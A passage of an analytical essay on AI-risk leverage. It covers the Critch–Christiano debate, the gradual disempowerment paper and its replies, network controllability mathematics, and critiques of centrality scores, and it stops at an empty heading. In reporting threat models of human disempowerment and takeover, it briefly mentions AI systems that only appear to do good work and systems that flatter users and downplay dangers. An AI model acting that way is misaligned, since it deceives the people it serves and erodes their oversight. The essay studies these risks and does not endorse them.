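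A game with invented payoffs shows how loyal AI systems could still leave their owners worse off. Two companies each decide whether to keep their meetings. If both keep them, each owner gets 3. If both drop them, each owner gets 1. If only one company drops them, its owner gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dropping the meetings is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so a loyal adviser that takes the rival's choice as given will recommend it. If both companies follow that advice, each owner gets 1 instead of 3.

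Several people in the discussion replied that a competent adviser would also see that both owners could get 3, and would propose an agreement. Suppose the companies sign a contract with a penalty of 2 for dropping the meetings. If the rival keeps the meetings, a company then gets 3 for keeping them and 2 for dropping them. If the rival drops them, it gets 0 for keeping them and −1 for dropping them. Human researchers would not need to work out such agreements in advance, because they could ask aligned systems to design them. Even uncooperative systems might choose to become cooperative if they thought their rivals might do the same. Alignment would then be the right node to work on.

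An adviser can draft the contract, but someone still has to enforce its penalties. Critch pointed out that antitrust law can block agreements between competitors. One participant expected governments to step in, because a handful of them hold most of the world's economic and military power, they regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Critch was less confident. He personally estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through a race between two or more cultures, each gradually giving up control of its technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

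Loyal AI advisers may also give bad advice. Another participant imagined two countries that hand military decisions to AI systems with good intentions but poor judgement of an opponent's resolve. Each system sincerely recommends an automatic threat, something triggers the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. The participant who expected governments to step in thought leaders were unlikely to hand over so much control, irreversibly, to systems that could not forecast this danger.

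The practical disagreement was about where one more researcher would do the most good, which is a question of leverage. Critch thought companies would pay for alignment anyway because they want products that work, so a new researcher could add more by studying how companies and countries might bargain. Christiano replied that few people were yet working on alignment, that a field is hard to expand quickly, and that customers may be satisfied with systems that only appear to do a good job. He accepted that coordination matters, but he expected more from helping existing institutions coordinate than from much of the technical research Critch recommended on how AI systems interact.

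### The arithmetic of almost aligned

Critch also defended his view with a sum. The number 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

Suppose that a million AI systems each have a 99.99% chance of never failing, and that humanity survives only if none of them fails. Humanity's chance of survival is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Critch meant this calculation as a warning against rounding "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned", not as a forecast. As a forecast, it would depend on two doubtful assumptions.

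This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, but many of them will be copies of the same model. If all one million were copies that failed together or not at all, the chance of no failure would be 99.99%. If they came from a hundred separate models, the chance would be about 99%. The exponent should therefore be the number of independent opportunities for failure, which could be far smaller than the number of systems. This is only partly reassuring, because when identical copies fail together, none is left working to help with the repair.

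The calculation also assumes that every failure is fatal. Among a million independent systems with these odds, about 100 will fail. If each failure has a 1% chance of being beyond repair, the chance of escaping disaster is about 37%. If only one failure in 10,000 is beyond repair, that chance rises to 99%. It can be close to zero or close to certainty, depending on how well people catch and correct mistakes.

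The calculation fits Critch's story about the boards better if 0.9999 is the fraction of the owners' wishes that survives each decision the system makes without a check. About 90% then survives after 1,000 such decisions, 37% after 10,000, and almost nothing after 100,000. A board that fully corrected the system every thousand decisions would keep the fraction from falling below about 90%, so cancelling the meetings allows the tiny errors to build into a large one.

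On this reading, the loss between checks depends on the error per decision times the number of decisions, so halving the error has almost the same effect as checking twice as often. Alignment research lowers the error, while an agreement to compete less fiercely makes frequent checks practical. Which lever is better depends on which improvement is easier to make.

### From companies to whole societies

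Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. They argued that these systems serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because the systems cannot function without human labour and thought. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, so companies have to produce what workers want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they cannot mistreat all of them at once.

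If AI does this work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues compared the result with "rentier states", countries funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. The governments of such countries depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but these states still have human rulers and soldiers. They therefore provide evidence that ordinary citizens can lose influence, but little evidence about whether everyone could.

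The paper is particularly relevant to the search for a single lever because it describes how a remedy in one place can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their wages. This protects their incomes, but they come to depend on a state that is losing its need for them. Kulveit and colleagues thought society could drift this way even if each AI system did exactly what its operator had specified. They concluded that aligning individual systems is "not sufficient" and called for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep human values and influence in a whole society of people and machines. They admitted that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing this. They expected direct limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more these limits reduce profits, the stronger the incentive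 to get around them.

### Replies to *Gradual Disempowerment*

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, raised an objection close to Christiano's. If wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are human. Most people might well lose their influence, a danger he took seriously, but it would pass to a small group of other people. He doubted that the last few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies would also lose control, because they could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson, who described his notes as very rough, guessed that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment was ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

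The paper's defenders answered that people who call an AI system aligned need to say whom it is aligned to, because a system might be loyal to an institution without being loyal to the person nominally in charge of it. The British tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but he has no real say in how much it takes or how the money is spent. An AI system loyal to the American state might leave the president to approve decisions that no human had shaped, while one loyal to the president personally would turn the republic into a dictatorship.

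Davidson asked in return why the leaders would not see this coming and change the system's goals. Another critic thought the royal example proved the opposite, because English kings lost most of their power through rebellion, an execution and an overthrow. That history looks more like a violent takeover than a slow, unnoticed drift.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the paper, and found it more convincing than he expected. In his version, many companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. Truthful systems remain on sale, but most people don't want them. This weakens his earlier reply and Christiano's, because an honest adviser's warnings help only people who choose that adviser and listen to it.

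Other readers defended work on narrower targets. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one argued that it might be better to directly secure the conditions a good outcome depends on than to try something "systemic", and asked for more concrete scenarios. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claimed that corrigibility, in a strong sense, would solve exactly this problem. A corrigible system is, roughly, one that does not resist correction. That would keep mistakes repairable, which is very valuable, judging by the arithmetic above. But Critch's boards stopped correcting a system that accepted correction, because the meetings took too long.

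Jedlička (2026) raised a more sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity*. He argued that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out organised opposition, political conflict and people's tendency to resist perceived threats to their freedom. He suggested that the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause an abrupt social upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička expected balancing loops to hinder the harm, whereas the usual objection to one-lever plans is that such loops will undo the remedy.

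The challenge is reasonable, but he overstated the omission. Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and organise, and whether states, markets and cultures would restrain one another. They argued that AI could weaken each restraint, for instance by replacing workers who strike and by helping governments stop protests before they start. Jedlička used historical analogies mainly as illustrations and did not estimate whether opposition would be quick or strong enough. The outcome may depend on timing, since a general strike is a powerful threat only while the economy still needs workers.

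### What would favour either side

Christiano and Davidson would put most of their effort into aligning each system, including making it honest with the people it serves. Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, sees some use in alignment, but he would have the next researcher work on the rules of competition. Kulveit and colleagues would also work on the incentives that connect companies, culture and governments.

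Events could favour one side only if both had agreed beforehand on what counts as aligned. Otherwise, anyone can blame a bad outcome on misalignment afterwards. One possible standard is that a system's owners would approve of its decisions after seeing a full account of them. The evidence would favour alignment as the high-leverage node if systems that met this standard kept meeting it as competition intensified, and their warnings led boards and governments to make lasting agreements. It would favour the rules of competition if boards instead shortened their reviews whenever a rival did, while admitting that they would prefer a common limit. That evidence would be stronger still if enforcing a limit restored the reviews without any change to the systems. Laboratories that consider pausing alone face a similar pressure to keep up with rivals.

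Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. A fall in labour's share would not settle the dispute, because Davidson expects one too. A more informative measure would be whether the people nominally in charge can still change what their systems do. A board could test this by ordering its automated managers to reverse a profitable policy, then recording how long the change took and how much business the company lost to rivals.

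## Mathematical results on how many nodes it takes to control a network

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, can make claim (b) exact. Engineers ask how many nodes an outside controller must push to bring every node to any chosen value, rather than whether anyone can steer the system reliably from one node. For some kinds of network, they can prove the answer. But since 2011, researchers using nearly the same equations have reached answers ranging from most of the nodes to one, depending on what they assumed about how a node behaves when nobody pushes it.

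### Controllability and the rank condition

The simplest models are linear, which means that doubling a push doubles its effect. If x is the list of all the nodes' values, a linear network follows

dx/dt = Ax + Gu

The left side is how fast each value changes. The matrix A, a table of numbers, records how strongly each node affects each of the others. The controller chooses the signals u, which can vary over time, and G records where each signal enters. The network is controllable if some choice of signals gives full control of it.

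Rudolf Kalman published the standard test in 1963. A signal first pushes the nodes it enters, a direction given by G. The links then carry the push onwards, in the direction AG, then A²G, and so on. A network of N nodes is controllable exactly when

rank [G, AG, A²G, …, Aᴺ⁻¹G] = N

The rank is the number of independent directions in the list. If it is less than N, some combinations of values cannot be reached with any signal.

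Suppose node 1 affects node 2 and node 2 affects node 3, with every link of strength 1. A signal entering at node 1 produces the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The matrix formed from these directions has rank 3, equal to the number of nodes, so one signal controls the whole chain.

In a hub network, node 1 affects three followers, nodes 2, 3 and 4. A signal at the hub produces only (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1), because the followers affect no other nodes, so the rank is only 2. All three followers receive the same input, so if they start equal they stay equal. Links of different strengths would not help, since the followers would then move in a fixed ratio. Full control takes three signals, one at the hub and one at each of two followers.

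### Counting driver nodes

Kalman's test is impractical for large networks. It checks one set of entry points at a time, and a network of only 30 nodes has more than a billion possible sets. It also requires the strength of every link, which is rarely known.

The control theorist C.-T. Lin removed the second difficulty in 1974. He showed that if a pattern of links is controllable for one choice of non-zero strengths, it is controllable for almost all of them. The exceptions are numerical coincidences that a slight change in one link's strength would remove. Engineers call this property structural controllability, and an analyst can test for it knowing only which links exist.

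In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks*, removed the first difficulty with an idea from graph theory. A matching is a set of links in which no two links start at the same node or end at the same node. A maximum matching is the largest such set, and computers can find one quickly even in big networks. If it contains M links, then

number of driver nodes = N − M, or 1 if N − M is zero

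A driver node is one that must receive its own outside signal. Roughly, each node can receive one independent instruction and pass on one. A node that a matched link points to gets its instruction from inside the network, and every other node needs one from outside. In the chain, both links are in the matching, so there is 3 − 2 = 1 driver node. In the hub network, all the links start at the same node, so only one can be in the matching, and there are 4 − 1 = 3 driver nodes.

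Liu and colleagues applied the formula to 37 real networks. Gene regulatory networks needed separate signals at 75% to 97% of their nodes, and a network of ownership among 7,253 US corporations needed them at 82%. Networks inside organisations needed far fewer, with one signal for the 77 nodes in a manufacturing company and two for the 46 in a consultancy. Sparse networks with a few large hubs needed signals at a much larger share of their nodes than dense networks in which everyone has a similar number of links. An industry in which a handful of suppliers serve thousands of customers would probably be a sparse network of this kind.

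These numbers are easy to misread as strong support for claim (b). The researchers also found that driver nodes tend not to be hubs, a result they called counterintuitive. The small example shows why. Two of its three drivers are followers, which affect no other node but need their own signals because the hub cannot move them separately. A list of driver nodes is therefore a poor guide to where to intervene, because it includes the nodes that are hardest to reach from elsewhere, whether or not anything depends on them.

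The number of drivers is also a poor guide to which nodes influence which. When the researchers shuffled the links at random but kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, the number of drivers barely changed. The set of drivers usually isn't unique either. In the hub network, any two of the three followers will do, so there are three equally good sets.

### What happens if nodes decay

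The formula also assumes that a node keeps its value indefinitely unless another node changes it, as nodes generally do in the networks that Liu and colleagues analysed. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* that real nodes seldom behave like this. Molecules break down, nerve cells return to their resting activity, and animals die. Cowan and colleagues added a term to the equation that makes each node drift back towards zero at its own rate.

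Mathematically, this drift is a link from a node to itself. No two of these self-links start or end at the same node, so together they form a matching that covers every node. So M = N, and the number of drivers falls to one for essentially any network. The ownership network that needed about 5,900 signals would need only one.

The hub example shows how this is possible. Suppose a controller sets the hub's level once a month. Each follower then keeps a fixed fraction of its previous value and adds the hub's new level. The three followers keep 50%, 70% and 90%, and all start at zero. The controller wants to raise only the last one to 1. The following sequence works.

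| Month | Hub's level | Follower that keeps 50% | Follower that keeps 70% | Follower that keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | −15 | −8.75 | −6.25 | −3.75 |
| 3 | 4.375 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The followers receive identical pushes but forget them at different speeds, and the controller exploits the difference. If all three kept 70%, their values would be the same every month, and no sequence could separate them. In the continuous version of the model, the rank condition holds only if the decay rates p₂, p₃ and p₄ of the followers satisfy

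(p₂ − p₃)(p₂ − p₄)(p₃ − p₄) ≠ 0

Under Lin's theorem, equal rates count as a coincidence that can be ignored. That seems reasonable for three unrelated species, but less obviously so for three companies that use the same software and budget by the same calendar.

A single signal may also have to enter the network at many nodes. It can reach a node only by entering there or somewhere upstream, so every node must be an entry point or downstream of one. Cowan and colleagues called the smallest set of entry points that achieves this the power dominating set. If a hundred suppliers depend on nobody else in the network, the signal must enter at all hundred. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) makes the same distinction between drivers and driven nodes, and notes that one driver may have to connect to every node in the network. Doostmohammadian (2019), in *Minimal Driver Nodes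 for Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Dynamical Systems*, counted the nodes a controller has to touch instead of the independent signals, and showed that this number can exceed the one from the matching formula. For instance, two separate rings of companies have a matching that covers everyone, so the formula gives one driver, but the controller still has to act on at least one company in each ring.

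In policy, a single signal could be one rule that a regulator applies to every laboratory at once. Such a rule is a single lever in the sense that one office controls it, but it acts on many nodes.

Cowan and colleagues called their own conclusion, that one input controls everything, "neither reasonable nor practical for real-world networks". They argued that a method is a bad guide to real control if it gives 82% or almost nothing for the same map, depending on whether the analyst draws the self-links. They conceded that the original assumption may be reasonable for a controller who acts much faster than the nodes decay. But many natural systems settle down after a disturbance, and a network cannot do so if its nodes never decay by themselves and it has no self-links.

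The criticism seems right, and it removes most of the support that the driver counts gave to claim (b), but it does not establish the opposite claim.

### The size of the push, and the problem of holding still

The definition of controllability sets no limit on the size of the inputs. In the table, the hub had to swing between 12.5 and −15 to move one follower by 1. If the followers instead kept 50%, 51% and 52% of their values, the same result would require hub levels of 5,000, then −5,050, then 1,275. An official who tried this on an industry would have to supply a huge number of chips one quarter and confiscate them the next.

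Engineers measure the effort as control energy, which here is the sum of the squared signals. It is about 400 in the first case and about 52 million in the second. A controller who could push the third follower directly would need an energy of 1. In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) found that the energy required depends strongly on the number of driver nodes, and that it is low enough for control to be feasible if every node receives its own signal. Adding driver nodes can therefore be worthwhile even when one is enough in theory.

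For this reason Cowan and colleagues thought it more useful to ask whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable than whether it is controllable. Engineers treat a state as unreachable if reaching it would take enormous inputs. Measurement poses a similar problem, because a controller can rarely observe every node and must estimate the values at the others. If the available measurements barely reflect some of those values, small errors can make the control scheme unstable. The usual remedy is to add signals or sensors.

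Controllability also doesn't guarantee that a controller can hold the network in a state it has reached. The third follower starts to decay again in the month after the table ends. Suppose the controller instead holds the hub at a constant level h. The followers then settle at 2h, 3⅓h and 10h. The controller can choose h to settle any one follower at a desired value, but that choice also fixes the other two. This illustrates a general rule that Cowan and colleagues cited from control engineering: a controller needs at least one independent signal for each quantity it holds at a chosen value.

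That rule supports claim (b) more firmly than any count of driver nodes does. Policies usually aim at lasting conditions, such as a low accident rate and wide access to the technology. One signal generally cannot hold both at independently chosen levels, though it may be able to hold one of them.

### Networks that are not linear

Real systems are nonlinear, and for a short time in 2011 this seemed to make them easier to control. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2011) argued in *Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics* that if links run both ways and each node has a single variable, any single node can serve as the driver and fully control the network, whatever its wiring. They divided the path to the target state into short steps and treated the system as linear during each step.

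Sun, Cornelius and colleagues (2011), in *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"*, refuted this with a network of two nodes. The controller pushes node 1, and node 2 obeys

dx₂/dt = x₂² + a(x₁² − x₂²)

If a is 0.5, the right side becomes 0.5x₁² + 0.5x₂². Squares are never negative, so node 2's value can never decrease, whatever the controller does to node 1. The method was flawed because even a nearby target may require a long detour, and a linear approximation that is accurate near the starting point may be useless along the way. The followers in the table, for example, all went to 12.5 on the way to values of 0 or 1.

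The lever in the example works in only one direction, which a linear model cannot show. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that define it, is similar because the laboratory cannot recall the copies.

Nonlinearity sometimes helps the controller, however. Sun and colleagues described a hub with two followers, one responding to the hub's level and the other to its cube. This network is controllable even though its linear approximation is not. If the links have strength 1 and the controller holds the hub at 2 for one period and at −1 for two, the first follower changes by 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the second by 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. The controller can move the second follower and return the first to where it began because the two respond differently to large and small pushes.

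A bigger advantage is that a nonlinear system can have several stable states, each with a basin of attraction, the set of conditions from which the system moves to that state unaided. A ball in hilly country settles in one valley or another, and moving it to the next valley only requires getting it over the ridge. Sun and colleagues noted that holding a network anywhere other than in a stable state generally requires direct control of all its nodes. But if the desired state is stable, the controller can push the system into that state's basin and then stop intervening. Some of these researchers had already developed a method for designing such pushes under practical constraints, such as when certain nodes are off limits or can move only one way. Social scientists study a related possibility, that a committed minority can tip a group from one convention to another.

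*Control Principles of Complex Networks* reviews a method that uses a network's feedback loops to choose which nodes to control. A feedback vertex set is a set of nodes that includes at least one from every loop. The controller forces these nodes, and any node that nothing else affects, to take the values they would have in the desired stable state. The remaining nodes contain no complete loop, so each depends only on nodes upstream of it, and under fairly mild conditions they settle one after another into the desired state. A network with thousands of nodes but few loops might need only a few interventions, although the controller must know that the desired state exists and what it looks like.

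### Reviving a collapsed network from one node

Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, directly compared the two ways of choosing nodes, using the links in 43 real networks of plants and pollinators. In their model, each species benefits from its partners, and nearly all species die out if the average strength of this benefit falls below a critical value. Raising the strength again is not enough to bring them back.

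For each network, they began in the collapsed state, held one pollinator at a constant abundance, as a conservation programme might, and slowly raised the strength of the benefit until all the species recovered. They repeated this for every pollinator and ranked the pollinators by how soon holding each one brought recovery. They then treated the network as linear, sampled 1,000 of the smallest possible sets of driver nodes, and ranked each species by how often it appeared in them.

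In most of the networks, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Species with many partners were usually best at reviving the network, while species with few ranked higher under the linear theory. One network had about 10¹² equally small sets of drivers, so choosing one of them would have been close to random. In a network of yeast genes, several genes could not revive the network at all, yet more than 80% of the driver sets included them.

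This is good evidence that a single node can have a very large effect on a complex system, and that some nodes have much larger effects than others. But the evidence comes from simulations, and the researchers acknowledged that they had studied one special kind of nonlinear control. They also held each pollinator at the same abundance without considering how much effort that would take, so the most effective node might not have the most leverage. The two rankings also addressed different problems. The linear ranking concerned the ability to reach any state, while the nonlinear one concerned recovery from collapse, which is closer to what a policymaker wants.

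### From full control to one outcome

In *Target control of complex networks* (2014), Gao, Liu and colleagues wrote that controlling an entire network is typically "neither feasible nor necessary", and studied how many drivers it takes to control a chosen few nodes. For tree-shaped networks, they proved that one node can control all the targets if each lies at a different distance from it. A hub's followers fail this condition because they are all one link away from the hub. A single target always meets it, so any node upstream of the target can control it. The theory of full control therefore overestimates how many drivers it takes to control only some of the nodes.

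Leverage needs a different calculation, since it concerns the size of an effect and not only whether the effect is possible. Suppose that a linear system settles down after a lasting push. Each node's change is then the sum of what it receives from other nodes and from outside:

x = Bx + u

Here x is the list of changes, B records how much each node changes for a unit change in each other node, and u is the outside push. Solving for x gives

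x = (I − B)⁻¹u

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The matrix (I − B)⁻¹ contains the total response of every node to a push at every other, including all the indirect routes.

An invented example has three nodes. A unit change in the supply of chips changes the laboratories' output by 0.5. A unit change at the laboratories changes deployers' use of AI by 0.6. Deployers feed back on the laboratories by 0.4, through revenue and data. A push at chips first reaches deployers with a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. It then circulates between deployers and laboratories, and each circuit multiplies it by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total is

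0.3 × (1 + 0.24 + 0.24² + …) = 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.39

The table gives the effect on deployers of a unit push at each node. It also gives the leverage if a unit push costs 2 at chips and 10 at every other node, and the effect if the feedback from deployers is 1.5 instead of 0.4.

| Where the push enters | Effect on deployers | Cost | Leverage | Effect with feedback of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
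| Chips | 0.39 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Laboratories | 0.79 | 10 | 0.08 | 6 |
| Deployers | 1.32 | 10 | 0.13 | 10 |

A push at chips has the smallest effect but the most leverage, because it is cheap. The ranking also depends on which outcome we want to change. If the aim were to change the laboratories, a push there would have an effect of 1.32, and a push at deployers would have an effect of 0.53. Laboratories would then be a better place to spend money than deployers, which reverses their order in the table.

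Stronger feedback multiplies all three effects by the same factor, about 7.6, because every route passes through the same loop, so it does not change which node is best here. But the larger effects take much longer to arrive. After one circuit of the loop, the push at chips has moved deployers by 0.37 with weak feedback and 0.57 with strong feedback, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. After ten circuits, the effect with strong feedback has reached about 2.1, still well below its eventual value of 3.

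Strong reinforcing loops also make forecasts sensitive to small changes in feedback. Raising the feedback from 1.5 to 1.6 increases the effect of a push at deployers from 10 to 25. Above about 1.67, each trip around the loop makes the disturbance larger, so the system never settles and the formula no longer applies. A balancing loop has a much milder effect. With feedback of −1.5, a push at chips still moves deployers by 0.16, about half of the 0.3 it would produce without feedback. A critic who points to a balancing loop must therefore show how strong it is.

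### What this means for the three claims

Claim (a), that no node determines the outcome alone, is true in the example because deployers respond to pushes at all three nodes. But a push at chips still has a predictable effect.

The mathematics partly supports claim (b). One signal cannot generally hold several outcomes at independently chosen levels, and in some nonlinear systems it cannot move even one outcome in both directions. In the example, a lasting push on chips alone always changes the laboratories and deployers in the ratio 5 to 3, so a government could not use chips to restrain the laboratories without also affecting deployers. It could still use chips to reduce deployment. No theorem rules out steering one outcome from one node, and in linear models this is often possible.

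Claim (c), that all nodes matter about equally, is the weakest. The entries of (I − B)⁻¹ would be equal only by coincidence, and even then differences in cost would usually make some nodes better targets than others. How unequal real nodes are has to be measured, because the algebra doesn't determine it.

Those measurements do not exist for the AI ecosystem. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* says that a full analysis requires an accurate map of the links, the rules by which the parts affect one another, and the numbers in those rules, and that researchers lack at least one of these for most complex systems. In 2015 the maps of interactions between human proteins covered less than 20% of the possible ones. Companies are harder to map than proteins because they hide their contracts and change suppliers when somebody studies them. A laboratory that loses its usual chip supplier looks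 for another, which adds a link that was not in B when the analyst made the calculation.

*Controlling complex policy problems* applied the driver count to models of social problems in which the modellers supplied the links. Mistakes in those links carry over into any result, and into the centrality scores that rank nodes by their position in such a diagram. In the invented example, an analyst who knew only that the feedback lies between 0.4 and 1.5 would be unsure of the size of every effect by a factor of almost eight, but would still correctly rank chips first. If a unit push at chips cost 4 instead of 2, however, deployers would be the better node.

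## Expert-drawn diagrams and simulations

When nobody has measured the links that the response formula requires, researchers often ask people who know the problem to draw a causal loop diagram, in which arrows marked plus or minus connect the variables. Some researchers then look for levers by scoring each variable on its position in the diagram. Others turn the arrows into equations and run simulations, which takes longer but is more reliable.

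### How a group draws the diagram

In 2014, members of one community drew a diagram of what causes childhood obesity there. A working group of 12, including people from health services and local government, developed it over four workshops, and 49 members of the wider community attended the last one (McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2016, *Quantifying a Systems Map*). Participants in such workshops name the variables and draw an arrow wherever they think a change in one directly changes another. They mark the arrow with a plus if the two variables move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. The group then looks for chains of arrows that return to their starting point.

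A hypothetical group might choose six variables for a leading AI laboratory: revenue, compute, capability, competitive pressure, public alarm and safety effort. If the group draws nine arrows between them, the diagram could contain the following four loops.

| Loop | Route |
|---|---|
| Investment | Capability → (+) revenue → (+) compute → (+) capability |
| Race | Capability → (+) competitive pressure → (+) compute → (+) capability |
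| Corner-cutting | Capability → (+) competitive pressure → (−) safety effort → (−) capability |
| Alarm | Capability → (+) public alarm → (+) safety effort → (−) capability |

A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, and one with an odd number is balancing. Only the alarm loop is balancing here. The corner-cutting loop is reinforcing because it has two minus signs. A more capable model puts rivals under pressure, everyone does less safety work, and the staff and time saved go into making models more capable.

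That depends on the group's belief that safety work slows a laboratory down. Someone else might change the last minus to a plus, because methods for making models follow instructions also made them more useful. The corner-cutting loop would then be balancing and the alarm loop would be reinforcing. A causal loop diagram records what its makers believe, so it depends on who took part and what period and place they had in mind.

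### Reading levers off a variable's position

Centrality scores promise a way to find the important variables without any further data. Betweenness centrality measures how often a variable lies on the shortest route between two others. For a diagram with n variables, the betweenness of variable v is

1 ÷ [(n − 1)(n − 2)] × Σ (shortest routes from s to t that pass through v ÷ all shortest routes from s to t)

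where the sum covers every ordered pair of other variables, s and t. In the AI diagram, for instance, competitive pressure has two equally short routes to capability, one through compute and one through safety effort, so each of those gets half a point for that pair.

Closeness centrality measures how few steps a variable needs to reach the others:

closeness of v = (n − 1) ÷ (sum of the shortest distances from v to every other variable)

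The invented diagram gives these scores.

| Variable | Betweenness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Compute | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Safety effort | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Competitive pressure | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Revenue | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Public alarm | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Researchers who use these scores reason that an effect fades as it passes along a chain. They therefore expect a variable with high betweenness to be an important link between other variables, and one with high closeness to spread change well.

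The obesity diagram had 114 variables and 209 arrows. McGlashan and colleagues calculated betweenness and counted the arrows entering and leaving each variable. "Kids with healthy weight" had the highest betweenness, followed by participation in sports, positive body image and junk food consumption. The researchers argued that raising physical activity by cutting soft drinks would have to work through three of these four variables. But the top-ranked variable was the goal itself, since the community wanted its children to have a healthy weight. Similarly, capability comes first in the AI table because the group drew the diagram around it.

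Counting arrows was more informative. Advertising and sponsorship by fast-food companies had the most outgoing arrows, seven, but no incoming ones, so the group had identified nothing that would change it. A healthy school curriculum had six outgoing arrows and one obvious way to change it, through school canteen policy. McGlashan and colleagues called the curriculum a promising leverage point. They considered both its influence and who could act to change it, a combination that neither centrality score measures.

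### Five drawings of the same system

The practice spread quickly. Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023), in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, found 29 papers that had used it, 22 of them published between 2021 and 2023. Some of these papers used the scores to support recommendations, for example on controlling malaria in Accra. Crielaard and colleagues tested whether drawing the same system slightly differently would change which levers scored highest.

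Their baseline diagram was about body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. In it, a group's idea of a normal BMI affects how much its members eat and exercise, and their behaviour in turn affects what the group regards as normal. The researchers then made four other versions, each of which a sensible modeller might have drawn:

(i) They spelled out how behaviour changes BMI, by adding energy intake, energy expenditure and the energy a body uses at rest.

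(ii) They made the same additions and also included age, height and weight, which a modeller would need to calculate the other quantities.

(iii) They merged eating and exercise into a single variable, healthy weight-related behaviour.

(iv) They removed a variable for the gap between a person's BMI and the BMI that person considers ideal.

They calculated betweenness and closeness for each version, both with and without the directions of the arrows, because published papers do both. Three of these four scores ranked the nodes inconsistently across the versions. On betweenness, the group's norm outranked individual BMI in the baseline, but BMI outranked the norm in version (i). A health department using the baseline might pay for a community-wide campaign, while one using version (i) might help individuals change their diets. Betweenness with directions agreed with betweenness without them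 on only two of the five diagrams, and the two closeness scores agreed on none.

Closeness calculated along the arrows did better. Among the variables that all five diagrams shared, it ranked the same one first in every version except (iii). Crielaard and colleagues suspected that this was a coincidence and that a different set of redrawings might favour another score. Five versions of one small diagram are too few to tell whether they were right.

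Version (iv) is especially interesting because it is numerically identical to the baseline. The baseline has two steps:

gap = BMI − ideal BMI

food intake = c × gap

where c is a constant. Version (iv) combines them:

food intake = c × (BMI − ideal BMI)

Exercise follows the same pattern. Simulations of the two versions would produce identical results, so any difference between their centrality scores comes from the drawing, not from the system's behavior.

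The same operation on the AI diagram has a large effect. Suppose public alarm rises in proportion to capability. The group could then leave out public alarm and draw an arrow straight from capability to safety effort, without changing how any remaining variable behaves. But the betweenness of safety effort would fall from 0.28 (joint second) to 0.08 (joint last). Someone looking for a lever would then drop safety effort from the shortlist because the group chose to leave out a different variable.

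### What the scores leave out

Crielaard and colleagues also identified six conflicts between the assumptions behind the scores and the contents of a causal loop diagram. The simplest is that some analysts ignore the arrowheads. In the AI diagram, revenue and competitive pressure both affect compute. Without arrowheads, revenue seems able to affect competitive pressure through compute, although no arrow leads from compute to competitive pressure.

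The scores also don't depend on whether an arrow is positive or negative. Changing the sign of the arrow from safety effort to capability turns one loop from reinforcing to balancing and another from balancing to reinforcing, but every number in the table stays the same. Even a powerful variable may be useless as a lever if it raises both something people want and something they don't.

Another problem is the reliance on shortest routes. Crielaard and colleagues compared causal influence to an infection because it spreads along every available route at once, and some routes may strengthen or cancel others. Shortest routes suit parcels, because a courier knows the destination and chooses the quickest way there.

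The scores distinguish variables only by their position, but a change in national policy may affect individuals faster and more strongly than one individual affects national policy. The scores also require variables not to overlap. A diagram of diets might include both the global food environment and a local supermarket's special offers, which are part of that environment, so it is unclear what intervening on one but not the other would mean. An AI diagram with separate boxes for "compute" and "chip supply" would have the same problem.

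The last conflict concerns combinations of interventions. Each score describes one variable at a time, so choosing the top three doesn't show whether three interventions would help or hinder one another. A study of criminal networks cited by Crielaard and colleagues adds to the doubts, because it found that removing a person with an important position made the network stronger.

### Possible repairs

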